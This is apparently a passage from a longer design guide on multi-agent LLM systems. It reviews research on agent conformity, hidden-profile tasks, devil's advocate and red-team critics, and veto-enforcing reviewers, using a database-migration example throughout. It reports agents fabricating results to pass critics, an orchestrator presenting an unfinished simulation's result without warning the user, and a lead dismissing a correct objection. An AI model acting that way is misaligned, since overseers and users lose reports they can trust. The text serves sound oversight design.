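A worker can also decide earlier than its written reasoning suggests. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that had just read their peers' responses and made them answer immediately. Depending on the model, 48.5% to 65.4% of the agents that would later change their answer already chose the new one. Among agents that changed their answer after rereading only their own work, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%. Having workers reason before they see the plan avoids this problem. Asking them to think carefully once they have seen it may come too late, because much of their reasoning may justify a choice they have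 already made.

The worker also has to be able to see its first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had a model complete statements, such as one naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model completed the statement again. When Qwen3.5-4B could see its earlier answer, it adopted the peers' answer on 8% of questions. When the researchers replaced the earlier answer with a note that the agent had submitted one, it adopted the peers' answer on 89%.

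The protection varies widely between models. With their earlier answers visible, Gemma-4-E4B gave in on 25% of questions, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. Ni and Zou included only questions that the model had first answered correctly. A visible first answer may work partly because models tend to repeat text in their context, in which case it would preserve wrong answers just as well.

Batra and colleagues found a related effect when they relabeled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one. The wording was unchanged, but the odds of the agent choosing that response's answer over the alternative rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. The program should therefore show each worker its first answer, clearly marked as its own. It should also avoid mentioning the lead's past success, since describing a peer's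 track record as strong rather than poor multiplied the odds of adopting its answer by 1.8 to 6.7.

Ni and Zou also varied what the peers got wrong. In some trials, the peers reasoned correctly from a false premise, for example that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy, so the capital of its country is Rome. The four models adopted the peers' wrong answer on 8% to 97% of these questions. When the peers gave the correct country but the wrong capital, the models did so on only 0% to 24%. The comparison is exploratory, and the messages also differed in length, but the first case is worrying because it closely resembles a plan in which the lead reasons well from a false premise.

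Agents that gave in had not necessarily lost their original premise. Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activations just before the second answer and looked for the unstated link, in this case Spain. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented the link far more often than an unrelated control. When the earlier answer was hidden, this held for all four. Representing a premise does not mean the model believes it, and the model may have worked it out again from the question. Still, a worker's agreement with the plan is weak evidence that it has lost its original premise. Most designers cannot inspect activations, but they can store each worker's first answer and read it later.

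All of these experiments used equal peers. In Ni and Zou's, a single peer giving only a wrong answer swayed agents on at most 10% of questions. A lead is also a single speaker, although its role may give it more weight. To test the protocol directly, a designer could run a planted-error test and randomize whether workers answer before or after seeing the plan.

### Discussion compared with voting

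After collecting the first answers, the program can count them as votes or let the workers discuss them. Batra and colleagues compared these options for three small open models, using groups of three copies of the same model. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over a vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. The vote needs only the first round of answers, so it uses less computation than debate, although Batra and colleagues describe the two as equal. In a fairer comparison, with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds, debate clearly helped only Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell when it reconsidered alone.

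Debate did reliably produce more agreement, including agreement on wrong answers. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after solitary reconsideration. To measure how much independence remained, Batra and colleagues used

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between agents' correctness. Three independent agents count as three voters, and three that are always right or wrong together count as one. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had first disagreed, debating groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for groups that reconsidered alone. For five agents the formula becomes $5/(1+4\rho)$. The shared-draw example has $\rho = 0.5$, so its five workers count as about 1.7.

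*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. Let $p_{i,t}$ be agent $i$'s belief in the correct answer after round $t$. Under the paper's assumptions about how agents update,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{i,t+1} \mid \text{rounds } 0,\dots,t\,] = p_{i,t}.$$

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Peers push an agent towards the truth in some runs and away from it in others, and these effects cancel out on average, so any gain has to come from the vote.

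*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms, and groups running on Llama-3.1-70B sometimes became more confident in the right disease than any member had been at the start. Simple averaging cannot produce this, but a martingale can, because it allows confidence to rise in some runs as long as it falls in others. The study covered only ten cases, and its two other models moved much less. It shows that discussion can do more than average the first opinions, but not that it improves them overall.

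Majority voting also uses far fewer tokens than debate. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the full debate used about eight times as many on the question-answering tasks and was 2.7 points less accurate. On the mathematics tasks, it used more than seven times as many and did equally well.

Counting answers also has a weakness, because it discards a correct minority. In the migration, the copying worker would lose the vote. Meng and Zhang measured how often each method returned a right answer when at least one of its candidate solutions was right. On the exam questions, majority voting did so 53% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. ODSA, in which workers read and compare solutions, did so 81% to 82% of the time. The methods generated different sets of candidates, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a fresh reader should compare the recorded reasons before anyone counts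 the answers.

### Facts that only one worker holds

When the evidence is spread across workers, every first answer can be wrong even though the workers together have enough evidence to find the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts that everyone shares favour a wrong choice, while the facts that only individuals hold favour the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of agents based on this idea.

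In one task, four agents choose between two towns and a hill during an emergency. They all know that the towns have shelter and supplies and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. The hill, which has a driveway, is the right choice, but no agent can rule out either town without a fact that another agent holds.

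Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Before discussion, agents were right in only 8% to 22% of cases. At that accuracy, a majority vote is unreliable even if the answers are independent. If five independent workers are each right 20% of the time, they produce a correct majority in 6% of cases. The tasks exaggerate the problem, because Li and colleagues kept only those that agents usually solved with full information and usually failed without it.

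They then changed how GPT-4.1 agents shared information on three of the tasks. With ordinary discussion, accuracy was 23.3%. Telling the agents to share everything raised it to 46.7%, and making each agent disclose all its facts in the first round raised it to 96.7%. Telling one agent to disagree also helped, though much less than forced disclosure. Evidently, the agents could combine the facts once they had them, but often didn't share them. This is good evidence that the program should require agents to record their facts as well as their answers, instead of relying on a general instruction to share.

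Forced disclosure is easy when each agent has only a few sentences to share. The copying worker has a whole table and can't paste it into a report, so it has to judge what matters. The designer's fixed questions help, since a question about repeated values would reveal the duplicates even if the worker didn't think they mattered. But fixed questions can't cover a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

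Anthropic's more recent experiment found the same weakness in most of the models it tested. Groups of four agents discussed and chose between two options in cases such as hiring or buying property, with 400 trials per model. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

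The Mythos 5 result suggests that a sufficiently capable model can bring out most of the hidden facts without a special protocol, though its groups still failed in about one case in seven. Anthropic concludes that performance improves with a model's intelligence, but on HiddenBench neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted group performance. A designer should therefore test groups of the model in use before deciding that forced disclosure is unnecessary. Both experiments also gave every agent an equal voice, whereas a lead that has already written a plan may be less open to a fact that conflicts with it.

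### Cost and workers without context

The cost depends mainly on whether workers answer a narrow question or attempt the whole task. ODSA, which has several workers solve the entire problem, cost 9 to 22 times as much as a single call. Checking premises costs much less. If each of five workers spends 6,000 tokens inspecting its data and writing a first answer, and another 2,000 comparing that answer with the plan, the total is 40,000 tokens. That would add 10% to a run of 400,000 tokens but two thirds to a run of 60,000. The workers would have needed to do some of the inspection anyway.

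The delay can be small because the lead can write its plan while the workers answer. If the plan takes two minutes and the slowest worker takes three, the blind answers add one minute, plus the time to list and resolve differences. That time is harder to predict because workers may report dozens of differences that don't matter, such as a preference for another column name. The lead may then start to skim them. Asking workers to report only differences that would change the result should help, though a worker may misjudge what matters.

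Some workers lack the information to answer. Forcing them to guess is worse than leaving them out, because the program will later show them the guess as their own answer, and they may defend it against a correct plan. The form should therefore accept "I can't tell from what I have". The program can also release background in stages, starting with the user's goal and definitions of important terms and ending with the lead's conclusions.

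A worker that hasn't seen the data may be better asked about its own task. The fifth worker in the migration writes the acceptance check and has seen none of the customer records, so it can't say whether IDs are unique. Before reading the plan, though, it could still say how it would detect a lost customer. If it proposed comparing names and addresses between the two databases, its answer would conflict with the plan's count of distinct IDs, which could expose the error even if the copying worker had missed it.

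## Assigning an agent to argue against or attack the plan

Independent first answers expose a false premise only if one of them happens to conflict with it. If nobody asks the copying worker about repeated IDs, its first answer may fit the lead's plan. To avoid relying on chance, a designer can assign an agent to look for faults in the plan.

A devil's advocate only has to argue against the plan, while a red-team agent has to produce a failing test, a counterexample or a record that contradicts it. Language models can write a case against almost anything, so a devil's advocate will attack a sound plan as well as a faulty one, and the lead learns nothing from the fact that it objected. A red-team agent may fail to find evidence against a sound plan, so the lead learns something from whether it finds any.

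### Arguing against the migration plan

The devil's advocate should enter after the lead has a plan but before any worker receives a brief, while the plan is still easy to change. At first, the program shows it only the user's request and the steps of the plan, without the lead's reasons. Hao and colleagues found that reasons make a wrong answer more persuasive, so the lead's reasons could win over the agent that is supposed to attack them. Once the devil's advocate has recorded its objections, it can read the reasons and add more.

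*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) describes a similar role, a Skeptic that criticizes essays after reading another agent's praise of them but is not allowed to score them. That restriction is worth copying, because an agent told to criticize is a poor judge of whether its criticism should prevail.

The devil's advocate should preferably run on a different model from the lead, since a copy of the lead may accept the same documentation. The designer should also check that the model stays in its role. *When Roles Fail* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of political statements, models drift from an assigned stance when the facts contradict it. Mistral Large drifted less than half as far on average as Claude Sonnet when acting as a charitable advocate in English, though both varied widely. Some drift could be useful, because a devil's advocate's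 failure to sustain its case is some evidence that the plan is sound.

An objection should count as a finding only if it identifies a step or premise, explains what would go wrong, and names an observation that would settle the matter. For the migration, the devil's advocate might write: "Steps 2 and 3 rely on customer IDs being unique, but only the documentation supports this. If the company ever imported customers from elsewhere, the overwrite rule could delete some of their records. Counting the IDs that occur more than once would settle this." The agent has not opened the table and doesn't know whether any ID repeats. It could just as plausibly warn that the new database will run out of space.

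The program can limit the devil's advocate to three objections and one reply to the lead's answers. Another agent then has to judge the exchange. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an adjudicator scores each challenge and rebuttal but makes no arguments, holds no position and can't see the debaters' personas. For the migration, the adjudicator should usually have an objection checked instead of deciding which side argued better, because a single query can show whether IDs are repeated.

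### Attacking the plan with tests

The red-team agent makes that check. It needs the plan, any objections from the devil's advocate, read-only access to the old database, and a scratch copy for testing the migration. It lists the plan's premises and tries to disprove each one. To test the premise that customer IDs are unique, it counts the IDs that occur more than once and finds about 3,000.

A repeated ID is not yet a finding, because it could belong to one customer who moved house, in which case overwriting the older row would be correct. The agent compares names and addresses, picks a pair of rows that clearly describe different people, and runs steps 2 and 3 on them in the scratch copy. One customer's record is lost, and the other customer ends up with both sets of orders. The agent submits the query, the two rows and the result of the trial, all of which the program can reproduce without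 relying on the agent's account. After the lead repairs the plan, the program runs the same trial again to catch a bad repair.

Running a test is safer than relying on a report that it was run. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how a comment claiming that a bug had been fixed could lead all six systems studied to accept faulty code. A worker's note that it "checked for duplicates" could have the same effect.

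The red-team agent stops when it has tested every premise on its list or used up its budget, and it reports which premises it did not reach. Without that report, the lead can't tell whether "no failures found" is based on two queries or twenty. The choice of model affects which tests the agent thinks of more than it affects their results, so a copy of the lead may never list uniqueness as a premise. Some objections also can't be settled by tests. Whether the company should combine the two customer bases has to be argued, and a devil's advocate can raise that question.

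### Assigned and authentic dissent among people

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Researchers later tested the idea on business decisions, and Charles Schwenk reviewed their results in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

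Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the dissenter also proposes an alternative. Among 25 groups working on a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. The better assumptions are encouraging for a case like the migration, where an assumption is at fault.

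The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is much more skeptical. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and considered compensation for an injured person. Each read arguments on a computer that appeared to come from the other members, but Nemeth's team had written them in advance. Some participants faced a dissenter who seemed to believe in high compensation, and others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Those who faced the seemingly sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own position.

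Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps if the group knows what the devil's advocate really thinks. In one condition the group knew that she agreed with the case she was making, in another that she disagreed, and in a third it didn't know. The arguments were again identical. Participants produced more and better solutions to a management problem only when the dissenter had not been asked to play the role. Even a devil's advocate known to believe her own arguments did not have this effect.

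Nemeth's explanation is that listeners engage differently with a role-player because they can't tell how her words relate to her beliefs and can't change the mind of someone who is acting. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says the closest substitute for a real dissenter is a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After choosing a stock, its staff spend several days writing a case against buying it, then answer questions about it. People may benefit from this because they spend days on the work, whereas a lead agent could write such a memo in seconds.

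Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible, because Schwenk compared using a devil's advocate with not using one, while Nemeth mainly compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Nemeth also measured thoughts and solutions, not whether groups avoided a mistake. Still, her first experiment suggests how the technique could backfire. If an assigned objection makes the lead rehearse its reasons for trusting the documentation, the lead may be harder to persuade when the copying worker reports real duplicates.

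### Whether models discount an assigned objector

Models may differ from people in how they argue an assigned dissent and how they respond to one. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people often argue superficially for views they don't hold, whereas an AI devil's advocate improved human groups' decisions under some conditions in an experiment by Chiang and colleagues. But that AI was arguing to people, and a model might weigh its objections differently.

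Some evidence suggests that the content of dissent affects models more than the conviction behind it. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) tested how often a model gave in to peers who backed a wrong answer. When the peers' messages were formatted as tool results and all three peers were wrong, the model gave in 97.75% of the time. When one of the three argued for the correct answer instead, the rate fell to 44.25%. It was 55.25% when the dissenter only stated the correct answer, and 67.5% when the dissenter supported it with weak arguments. Most of the benefit came from the presence of another answer, and poor arguments reduced it. A devil's advocate with a good point and little evidence should therefore make the point briefly, without adding weak arguments.

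These trials do not settle whether models discount assigned dissent, because the dissenter was always right and the trials did not vary its role. There is some reason to expect that models do, since the copies in Barkett's study responded to labels of seniority, at least when the prompt also stated whose judgment came first.

A designer can test whether the lead discounts objections from an agent assigned to argue against the plan. The lead receives the same plan and objection in two versions, with the objection attributed either to that agent or to a worker. If the lead changes faulty plans less often when the objection is attributed to the assigned agent, it is discounting the objection because of the role. The test also needs sound plans, for which discounting objections would be an advantage.

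The devil's advocate can also help the lead judge its objections. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents publicly defended deliberately flawed positions, such as a climate bill with no clear means of enforcement. Off the record, some attributed their public stance to their role. After the debate, the program can therefore release the devil's advocate from its role and ask it privately which objections it would keep. The answer may be unreliable, but it separates the objections the agent still endorses from those it made only because the role required them.

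### Scaling dissent to difficulty and agreement

An agent that objects to everything with equal force wastes effort and may teach the lead to ignore its objections. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Catfish Agent, which adjusts how often and how forcefully it intervenes in teams of agents answering medical questions. It is named after the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them active. In two earlier multi-agent systems, agents had settled on an answer without real discussion in 61% to 89% of difficult questions.

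A Moderator first classifies each question as basic, intermediate or advanced. It answers basic questions alone, and the Catfish Agent then reviews its reasoning and comments if it finds a significant problem. The Moderator makes the final decision.

For an intermediate question, the Moderator recruits several experts and assigns the Catfish Agent a specialty. The experts give independent first answers and then take turns responding to one another. Meanwhile, the Catfish Agent challenges them on missed diagnoses and weak justifications. Discussion ends at a round limit. It ends earlier if the experts agree or fall silent and two consecutive challenges have failed to provoke real disagreement.

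Advanced questions go to several teams in sequence, each with a leader that assigns subtasks. The Catfish Agent chooses its own medical persona and can move between teams. Team members must respond to its challenges. The Moderator combines the teams' work and can call in another Catfish Agent before deciding.

The Catfish Agent adjusts its tone to how the group is agreeing. If agents start to converge on thin evidence, it gently asks them to consider alternatives. If they reach a conclusion without solid support, it questions their assumptions more pointedly, and if they agree quickly and uncritically, it challenges them outright. In the migration, five reports in a row that raise no concerns would call for the strongest tone. Five correct reports on a sound plan might also call for it, since quick agreement can look the same whether or not the plan is sound.

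The table gives accuracy on the difficult questions from nine medical benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. The middle column shows the better of two earlier multi-agent systems, MedAgents and MDAgents.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | Best earlier team | Team with Catfish Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA | 32.0% | 43.0% | 50.0% |
| PubMedQA | 9.0% | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| MedMCQA | 25.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
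| MedBullets | 19.1% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| MMLU (medical) | 24.7% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 21.0% | 8.0% | 50.0% |
| MedExQA | 18.0% | 19.0% | 24.0% |
| MedXpertQA, reasoning | 7.0% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| MedXpertQA, understanding | 6.0% | 6.0% | 19.0% |

The Catfish team scored 9 to 33 percentage points higher than a single model call when both used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. With GPT-4o, it beat the best earlier team by only three, two and one questions on three tests that combine images and text, each using 50 questions.

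These comparisons probably overstate the value of dissent. Much of the 42-point gain on MMLU-Pro arises because the earlier teams did worse than GPT-4o on its own. The benchmark's questions were also chosen partly because existing models did badly on them, which favours any new system that answers differently.

A better test is to remove the Catfish Agent from the same system. On MedQA, this lowered accuracy from 50% to 36% and raised the share of intermediate questions on which no agent spoke up from 17% to 62%. Removing only the tone adjustments lowered accuracy to 45%. The set has just 100 questions, so the 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 28 points if the runs are treated as independent, and the 5-point drop from removing the tone adjustments could easily be due to chance.

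### Making every agent contrary

The Catfish Agent is a single dissenter, but the first version of HiddenBench includes a trial in which the whole group became more contrary. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) introduced HiddenBench in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*. In the trial, four GPT-4.1 agents worked on three versions of the evacuation task, 30 times each. Instructions in the five versions of the prompt ranged from seeking consensus, through challenging each other's reasoning, to opposing every claim and trying to dominate the conversation.

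The share of agents that chose correctly rose from 17.8% under the most cooperative prompt to 33.9% under the most hostile one. But the share of groups in which a majority chose correctly peaked at 20% under a moderately cooperative prompt and fell to zero under the most hostile one. Li and colleagues conclude that contradiction improves individual judgment but prevents consensus.

The improvement in judgment is doubtful, because an agent guessing among three sites would be right 33.3% of the time. Agents told to reject every agreement may have just spread their answers across the options. If all four had guessed independently, at least three would have been right in about 11% of runs, or 10 of the 90. In fact, no run had three right answers, which suggests that the agents were avoiding each other's answers. The forced disclosure that Li and colleagues tested later is a better remedy.

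Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, used eight prompts to set each agent's attitude separately, from independent "troublemaker" to agreeable "peacemaker". Pairs of agents, running on Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or one of each, debated for five rounds. The best pairs usually combined the two attitudes and the worst were usually very agreeable, so Yao and colleagues recommend mixing them.

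But the gains from mixing are small. On a test of common sense, the best of 45 combinations for two Qwen agents scored 83.87%, against 83.62% with no assigned attitudes. That is three more correct answers out of about 1,200. When the two agents ran on different models, the best of 81 combinations, a pair of troublemakers, scored 82.06%, against 81.00% with no assigned attitudes. Choosing the best of so many combinations on the same questions also exaggerates the gains. The safer conclusion is that a team shouldn't consist entirely of agreeable agents.

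Adding a judge helped more. On MMLU-Pro, two Qwen agents scored 66.6% without a judge and 71.1% when a third agent chose between their answers, perhaps because two debaters can't outvote each other. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect. But the main difficulty with a lead agent is that it has its own answer to defend, and this judge had none.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents rarely switched from a wrong majority view to the right answer, but these switches had the strongest positive association with accuracy. Part of that association is arithmetic, since an agent that was already right can't improve the result by staying right. Still, the finding suggests measuring a devil's advocate by how many wrong majorities it overturns rather than how much discussion it generates.

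### Tests with a mistaken lead

All of these debates mainly test whether dissent protects agents from their peers' errors. The 2024 experiments by Huang and colleagues come closer to addressing a mistaken lead agent, but they test the protective methods and mistaken leads separately.

Two early methods, Challenger and Inspector, tried to help a team recover from a faulty member. Challenger adds a passage to every agent's instructions allowing it to challenge the others' results. Inspector adds an agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. Neither method quite creates a devil's advocate, which would have to argue against the plan even if it found nothing wrong, because agents using Challenger can choose not to object and the Inspector is meant to correct only real errors.

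Huang and colleagues tried both on a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, which solved 76.2% of 164 programming problems. When they altered the coder's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, the team's score fell to 43.3%. The Challenger instructions raised it to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4%, and the two together to 75.0%, which recovered about 96% of the loss. With no faulty agent, the Challenger instructions lowered the score from 76.2% to 74.6%. That difference is about three problems and could be chance, but a drop like this is to be expected when agents challenge correct work.

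In a separate test, Huang and colleagues compared faults in agents that assign work with faults in agents that carry it out. In MetaGPT, a simulated software company, the team scored 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. In Camel, a two-agent system, the score was 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was. The gaps are small, but both suggest that faults do more damage in the agent assigning work. The researchers did not try the Challenger or Inspector in these cases, so the high recovery rate for those methods applies to faulty workers.

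Later results suggest that permission to object is often not enough. In the Catfish experiments, the experts could always voice disagreement, but without the Catfish Agent they stayed silent on 21 of 34 intermediate questions. Workers may need to be asked specifically to look for errors, as the teams in Fukui's code review were.

The Catfish system also provides a small test of dissent aimed at a lead, because its Moderator makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues describe a basic question on which the Moderator gave a wrong diagnosis, then corrected it after the Catfish Agent pointed out a flaw. Here an objection did change a lead's decision, but this is one chosen example, and the Moderator had not yet assigned any work. Accuracy on MedQA rose from 36% to 39% when the Catfish Agent advised only the Moderator, and to 44% when it worked only within the teams. Neither gain is conclusive,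 because the test used 100 questions.

A planted-error test on the migration could fill this gap by comparing runs with no critic, a devil's advocate, a red-team agent, and both critics. Matching runs without planted errors would show how often each critic makes a sound plan worse.

### The cost to sound plans

A devil's advocate that follows its instructions raises a false alarm on every sound plan, so its value depends on how well the lead can tell good objections from bad ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of plans that contain an error, $a$ the chance that an objection leads to the repair of a faulty plan, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a sound one. If a missed repair and a spoiled plan are equally costly, the devil's advocate helps when

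$$\pi a > (1-\pi)\,b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If 5% of plans are faulty, a devil's advocate does more good than harm only if the share of faulty plans it helps repair is more than 19 times the share of sound plans it spoils. One that leads to the repair of 40% of faulty plans would therefore do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about 2% of sound ones.

The team without the Catfish Agent got 64% of the difficult MedQA questions wrong, so dissent would raise accuracy there if its chance of correcting a wrong answer was more than 0.56 times its chance of spoiling a right one. It could therefore have helped even if it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This makes the gains on those questions weak evidence about routine work, where the lead is usually right.

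The Catfish system limits dissent to difficult tasks, which would help, but its Moderator decides which tasks are difficult. If the lead believes the documentation, it has no reason to class the migration as anything but basic. The designer could instead require a full critique whenever a step deletes or overwrites data, regardless of how difficult the lead thinks the step is.

A devil's advocate that is required to raise three objections may invent some when it runs out of real ones. For example, it might claim that the old system's logs show failed imports when it has never seen any logs. The program should therefore accept fewer than three objections and reject factual claims that don't identify a source.

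Longer discussions use more tokens as well as more time. If a challenge goes to all five workers, and each rereads 5,000 tokens of discussion and writes a 500-token reply, the challenge uses 27,500 tokens. In the migration, only the copying worker would have anything to add. If the objection went to the red-team agent first, checking it would take one query and a look at a few pairs of rows.

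## Giving a reviewer the power to block

Suppose the red-team agent submits its trial run, in which one customer vanished and another ended up with both customers' orders. The lead replies that these two customers must be a rare exception and sends out the briefs anyway, even though the objection was specific, reproducible and correct. In the usual design, the lead can return a worker's output for revision, but no agent can return the lead's plan.

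A veto lets a reviewer block a plan or output. It affects the uptake of objections, because the lead can no longer proceed just by disagreeing with them. It also makes the reviewer's mistakes more harmful. A false rejection, where the reviewer blocks a correct plan or output, can delay sound work or push the lead into changes that break it.

### Writing the rules

The designer should fix the rules before the run, since a lead that could adjust them along the way could also weaken them.

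The reviewer can examine the plan, a single step or the finished output. A faulty plan is easiest to fix before any worker has started, but a reviewer without access to the data can only judge whether the plan agrees with the lead's assumptions. If the reviewer examines a step just before it runs, it can see the results of earlier steps. The finished output is often the easiest to review, but by then it is too late to prevent anything irreversible. In the migration, the reviewer should check the plan, then the step that overwrites rows, and finally the new database before the company switches to it.

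The reviewer should see the user's request, the plan, the workers' independent first answers and the old database. It should not see the lead's reasoning at first, for the same reason the devil's advocate shouldn't. The program should also leave out any description of the lead as senior or expert, since such descriptions misled the auditor in the clinical pipeline.

A reviewer who rejects a result should identify the step at fault and include evidence that the program can reproduce, such as a query or a failed trial. The red-team agent's finding would qualify. A reviewer who has a worry but no evidence can record it as a concern.

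The number of votes needed to block a plan matters more than it may seem. Suppose each reviewer blocks 60% of faulty plans and 17% of sound ones, and that reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Faulty plans blocked | Sound plans blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 17% |
| Any one of three can block | 94% | 43% |
| Two of three must agree | 65% | 8% |

Requiring two votes out of three to block beats a single reviewer on both counts, though by less if the reviewers are copies of one model and share its errors. But it would let the migration through if only one reviewer had queried the customer table. A sensible compromise is to let one vote block if it comes with reproducible evidence, and to require two otherwise.

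Retries also need a limit. If a reviewer catches a faulty plan 60% of the time and the lead submits the same plan three times, the plan has a 78% chance of passing at least once, assuming the reviews are independent. The program should therefore keep the original finding open and repeat its test on every revision. After two failed revisions, the program should stop.

The lead can't settle the resulting deadlock, because that would restore the power the veto took away. A person should decide after reading the plan, the finding and the lead's reply. Until then, the company keeps using the old database.

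### Enforcing a veto in code

The program has to control whether the lead can proceed. If the lead were only told to wait while the reviewer objects, it would still decide whether a comment counts as an objection and whether its revision answers it. The program therefore sends no briefs until it has recorded an approval for that exact version of the plan, and any later edit cancels the approval. The program also holds the password for writing to the new database and chooses what the reviewer sees. If the lead wrote the reviewer's brief, it might leave out the customer table because it thought the table didn't need checking.

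*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran et al., 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis that enforces vetoes. A planner writes the plan and the criteria the result must meet, and the user approves both before work begins. Other agents write and run the code. Separate critics then check the code, the charts and the finished output, and each can reject work in its own area. Ordinary code, not a language model, decides which step comes next, so no agent can skip a critic. When work is rejected, the team that produced it tries again under the same plan. If the work keeps failing, or if critics reject it for conflicting reasons, a person decides what to do.

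The company's figures cover 522 customer sessions. The work passed on the first attempt in 130 of them and after critics sent it back in another 351. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41 (7.9%). In the 392 sessions that did not pass on the first attempt, 38.6% of the credits charged to customers went to repeat attempts. The 109 sessions with six or more extra attempts used 68% of the credits spent on repeats, which is a good argument for a low retry limit.

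Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that their critics cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9%, but the 75% assumes that every session that needed a retry contained a real error. They did not measure false rejections, and they argue that these correct themselves because later attempts converge on approval. The customer still pays for those attempts. If the critics often rejected sound work, the initial error rate was lower than 75% and part of the money spent on recovery was wasted.

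The design is also weak when the planner is wrong, because the planner writes the criteria too. In the migration, the lead would probably require the number of distinct IDs to match, and the damaged database would pass. The system includes a critic for plans, but the published figures cover only the critics of code, charts and output. At least one criterion should come from outside the plan. The fifth worker's independent first answer, which proposed comparing names and addresses, would be a good source.

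Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, gave a committee of critics a veto in Paimon, an orchestrator-worker system that simulates materials atom by atom. Each worker operates one scientific software package. The system calls the committee before the worker that runs the main simulation program can submit a job, so that a faulty script doesn't waste computing time. For other workers, it calls the committee when they try to finish a subtask.

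Each critic reads the worker's full history and votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. A critic votes Malicious when the worker recognizes it has failed and fabricates results to get past the checks, and one such vote fails the subtask. A single Reject sends the work back. Concerns send it back only if they make up more than half of the votes, so with the two critics that Park and colleagues used, one Concern is not enough. The worker receives a summary of the criticism and revises. If the critics are still dissatisfied after two turns, the system marks the subtask as failed. It can then restart the worker with a blank memory, or report the failure to the orchestrator along with the critics' last feedback.

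The critics raised the share of correct simulation scripts from 72% to 95% on a heat-conduction task and from 19% to 34% on a harder copper-deposition task, with 100 scripts in each condition. On the heat-conduction task, workers often left out an option needed to calculate heat flow. Without it, the simulation would have run normally and produced plausible but wrong numbers. The critics caught the omission by comparing the script with the software's documentation. Some of the improvement may come from the critics running on a stronger model than the worker, or from the system's ability to restart a subtask up to ten times.

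These critics mainly check whether a worker has followed its instructions. If the instruction is to overwrite any row whose ID already exists, a worker that does so could earn a Pass. In one of 30 full experimental runs with critics, the orchestrator reported a result from a simulation that had not run long enough and did not warn the user. The critics reviewed only subtasks, so they did not check this report before it reached the user. To stop the lead's errors from propagating, the program would have to apply the same gate to the lead's plan and final report.

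### Correct criticism that changes nothing

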